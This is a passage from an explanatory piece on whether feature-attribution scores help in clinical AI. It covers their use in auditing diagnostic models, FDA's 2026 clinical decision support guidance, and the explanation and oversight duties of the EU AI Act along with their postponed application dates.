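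Even if much of this criticism is right, attribution scores can still be useful, especially for auditing models. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied models that seemed to detect COVID-19 very accurately from chest X-rays but did much worse on images from other hospitals. After validation revealed this failure, attribution helped explain it by showing that the models relied partly on features such as text markers at the edges of the images, so developers knew what to fix. Similarly, Liao and colleagues used interaction scores to find language model diagnoses that relied on absent findings.

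Ghassemi and her co-authors also see a role for explanations in troubleshooting and audit, so the disagreement is about whether they help with decisions about individual patients. A doctor has to act after seeing one explanation, whereas an auditor can examine hundreds of cases, discard false leads and confirm a suspicion by experiment.

Even there, attribution may help people contest a decision. Suppose a model diagnoses myasthenia gravis mainly because the record mentions a family history of it. A high score for that entry gives the doctor a reason to ask the patient whether it is correct, and the patient may reply that the relative had a different disease. The doctor only has to check a fact, not judge the model's reasoning. This is the most plausible benefit of showing scores at the bedside, but the trials described above don't measure it, because they count correct diagnoses on records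 that contain no mistakes for a patient to correct.

### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for the exemption:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
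2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians normally discuss, such as symptoms and individual test results.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement and doesn't replace it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

A model that analyzes X-rays fails the first condition no matter how well its output is explained. A language model that suggests diagnoses from a written note could qualify, so the fourth condition matters most for attribution. To meet that condition, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the validation results. It also recommends that the output include relevant patient facts and identify missing or unexpected data.

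None of this requires feature scores. FDA comes closest to requiring them in an example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The software fails the fourth condition partly because the clinician has no information about the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A short list of findings, with or without numbers, might supply that information. For the endocarditis case, the list would name the fever and the murmur, but it might not show that the model needed both.

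In another example, software for kidney disease meets the condition by showing how a patient's details match the criteria in a treatment guideline. This is straightforward for a program that follows the guideline. A language model may not follow any stated criteria, and a written account of how the patient matches the guideline could be a justification made up afterwards. FDA doesn't explain how a developer should deal with this.

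Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. FDA notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion, increases under time pressure. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't clarified which decisions count as time-critical.

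If software fails a condition, FDA can regulate it as a device, which may involve a review before sale, but the failure doesn't ban the software. The recommendations are not binding, and a developer may satisfy the law in another way.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include two groups that matter for health care. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical software if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Annex III lists particular uses, including the triage of emergency patients.

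Four articles of the Act bear on explanations:

- **Article 13** requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover matters such as accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. The article mentions interpretation tools as an example of what may help.
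- **Article 26** requires hospitals and other users to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision.

No article requires feature scores. A developer could offer them as an interpretation tool under Article 14, but would still need evidence that clinicians who use them interpret the output correctly. Given the trial results, the developer can't assume that they will.

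Article 86 also covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A patient could invoke it if their place in an emergency queue depended on a triage system, but not if their doctor used diagnostic software that is high-risk only as a medical device. Other laws may give patients rights in the second case.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed three of these four articles without changing the text of any of them. Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, including medical devices. Article 86 still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed to December 2027, so it is unclear how much use anyone can make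 of Article 86 before then.

The amendment lets the European Commission limit the duties for medical devices under Articles 13 and 14, among others, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. It can't use this power to limit Article 26 or Article 86.

Diagnostic products on the market before August 2028 are also exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore still be using a diagnostic model in 2031 that has never had to meet Article 13 or 14.
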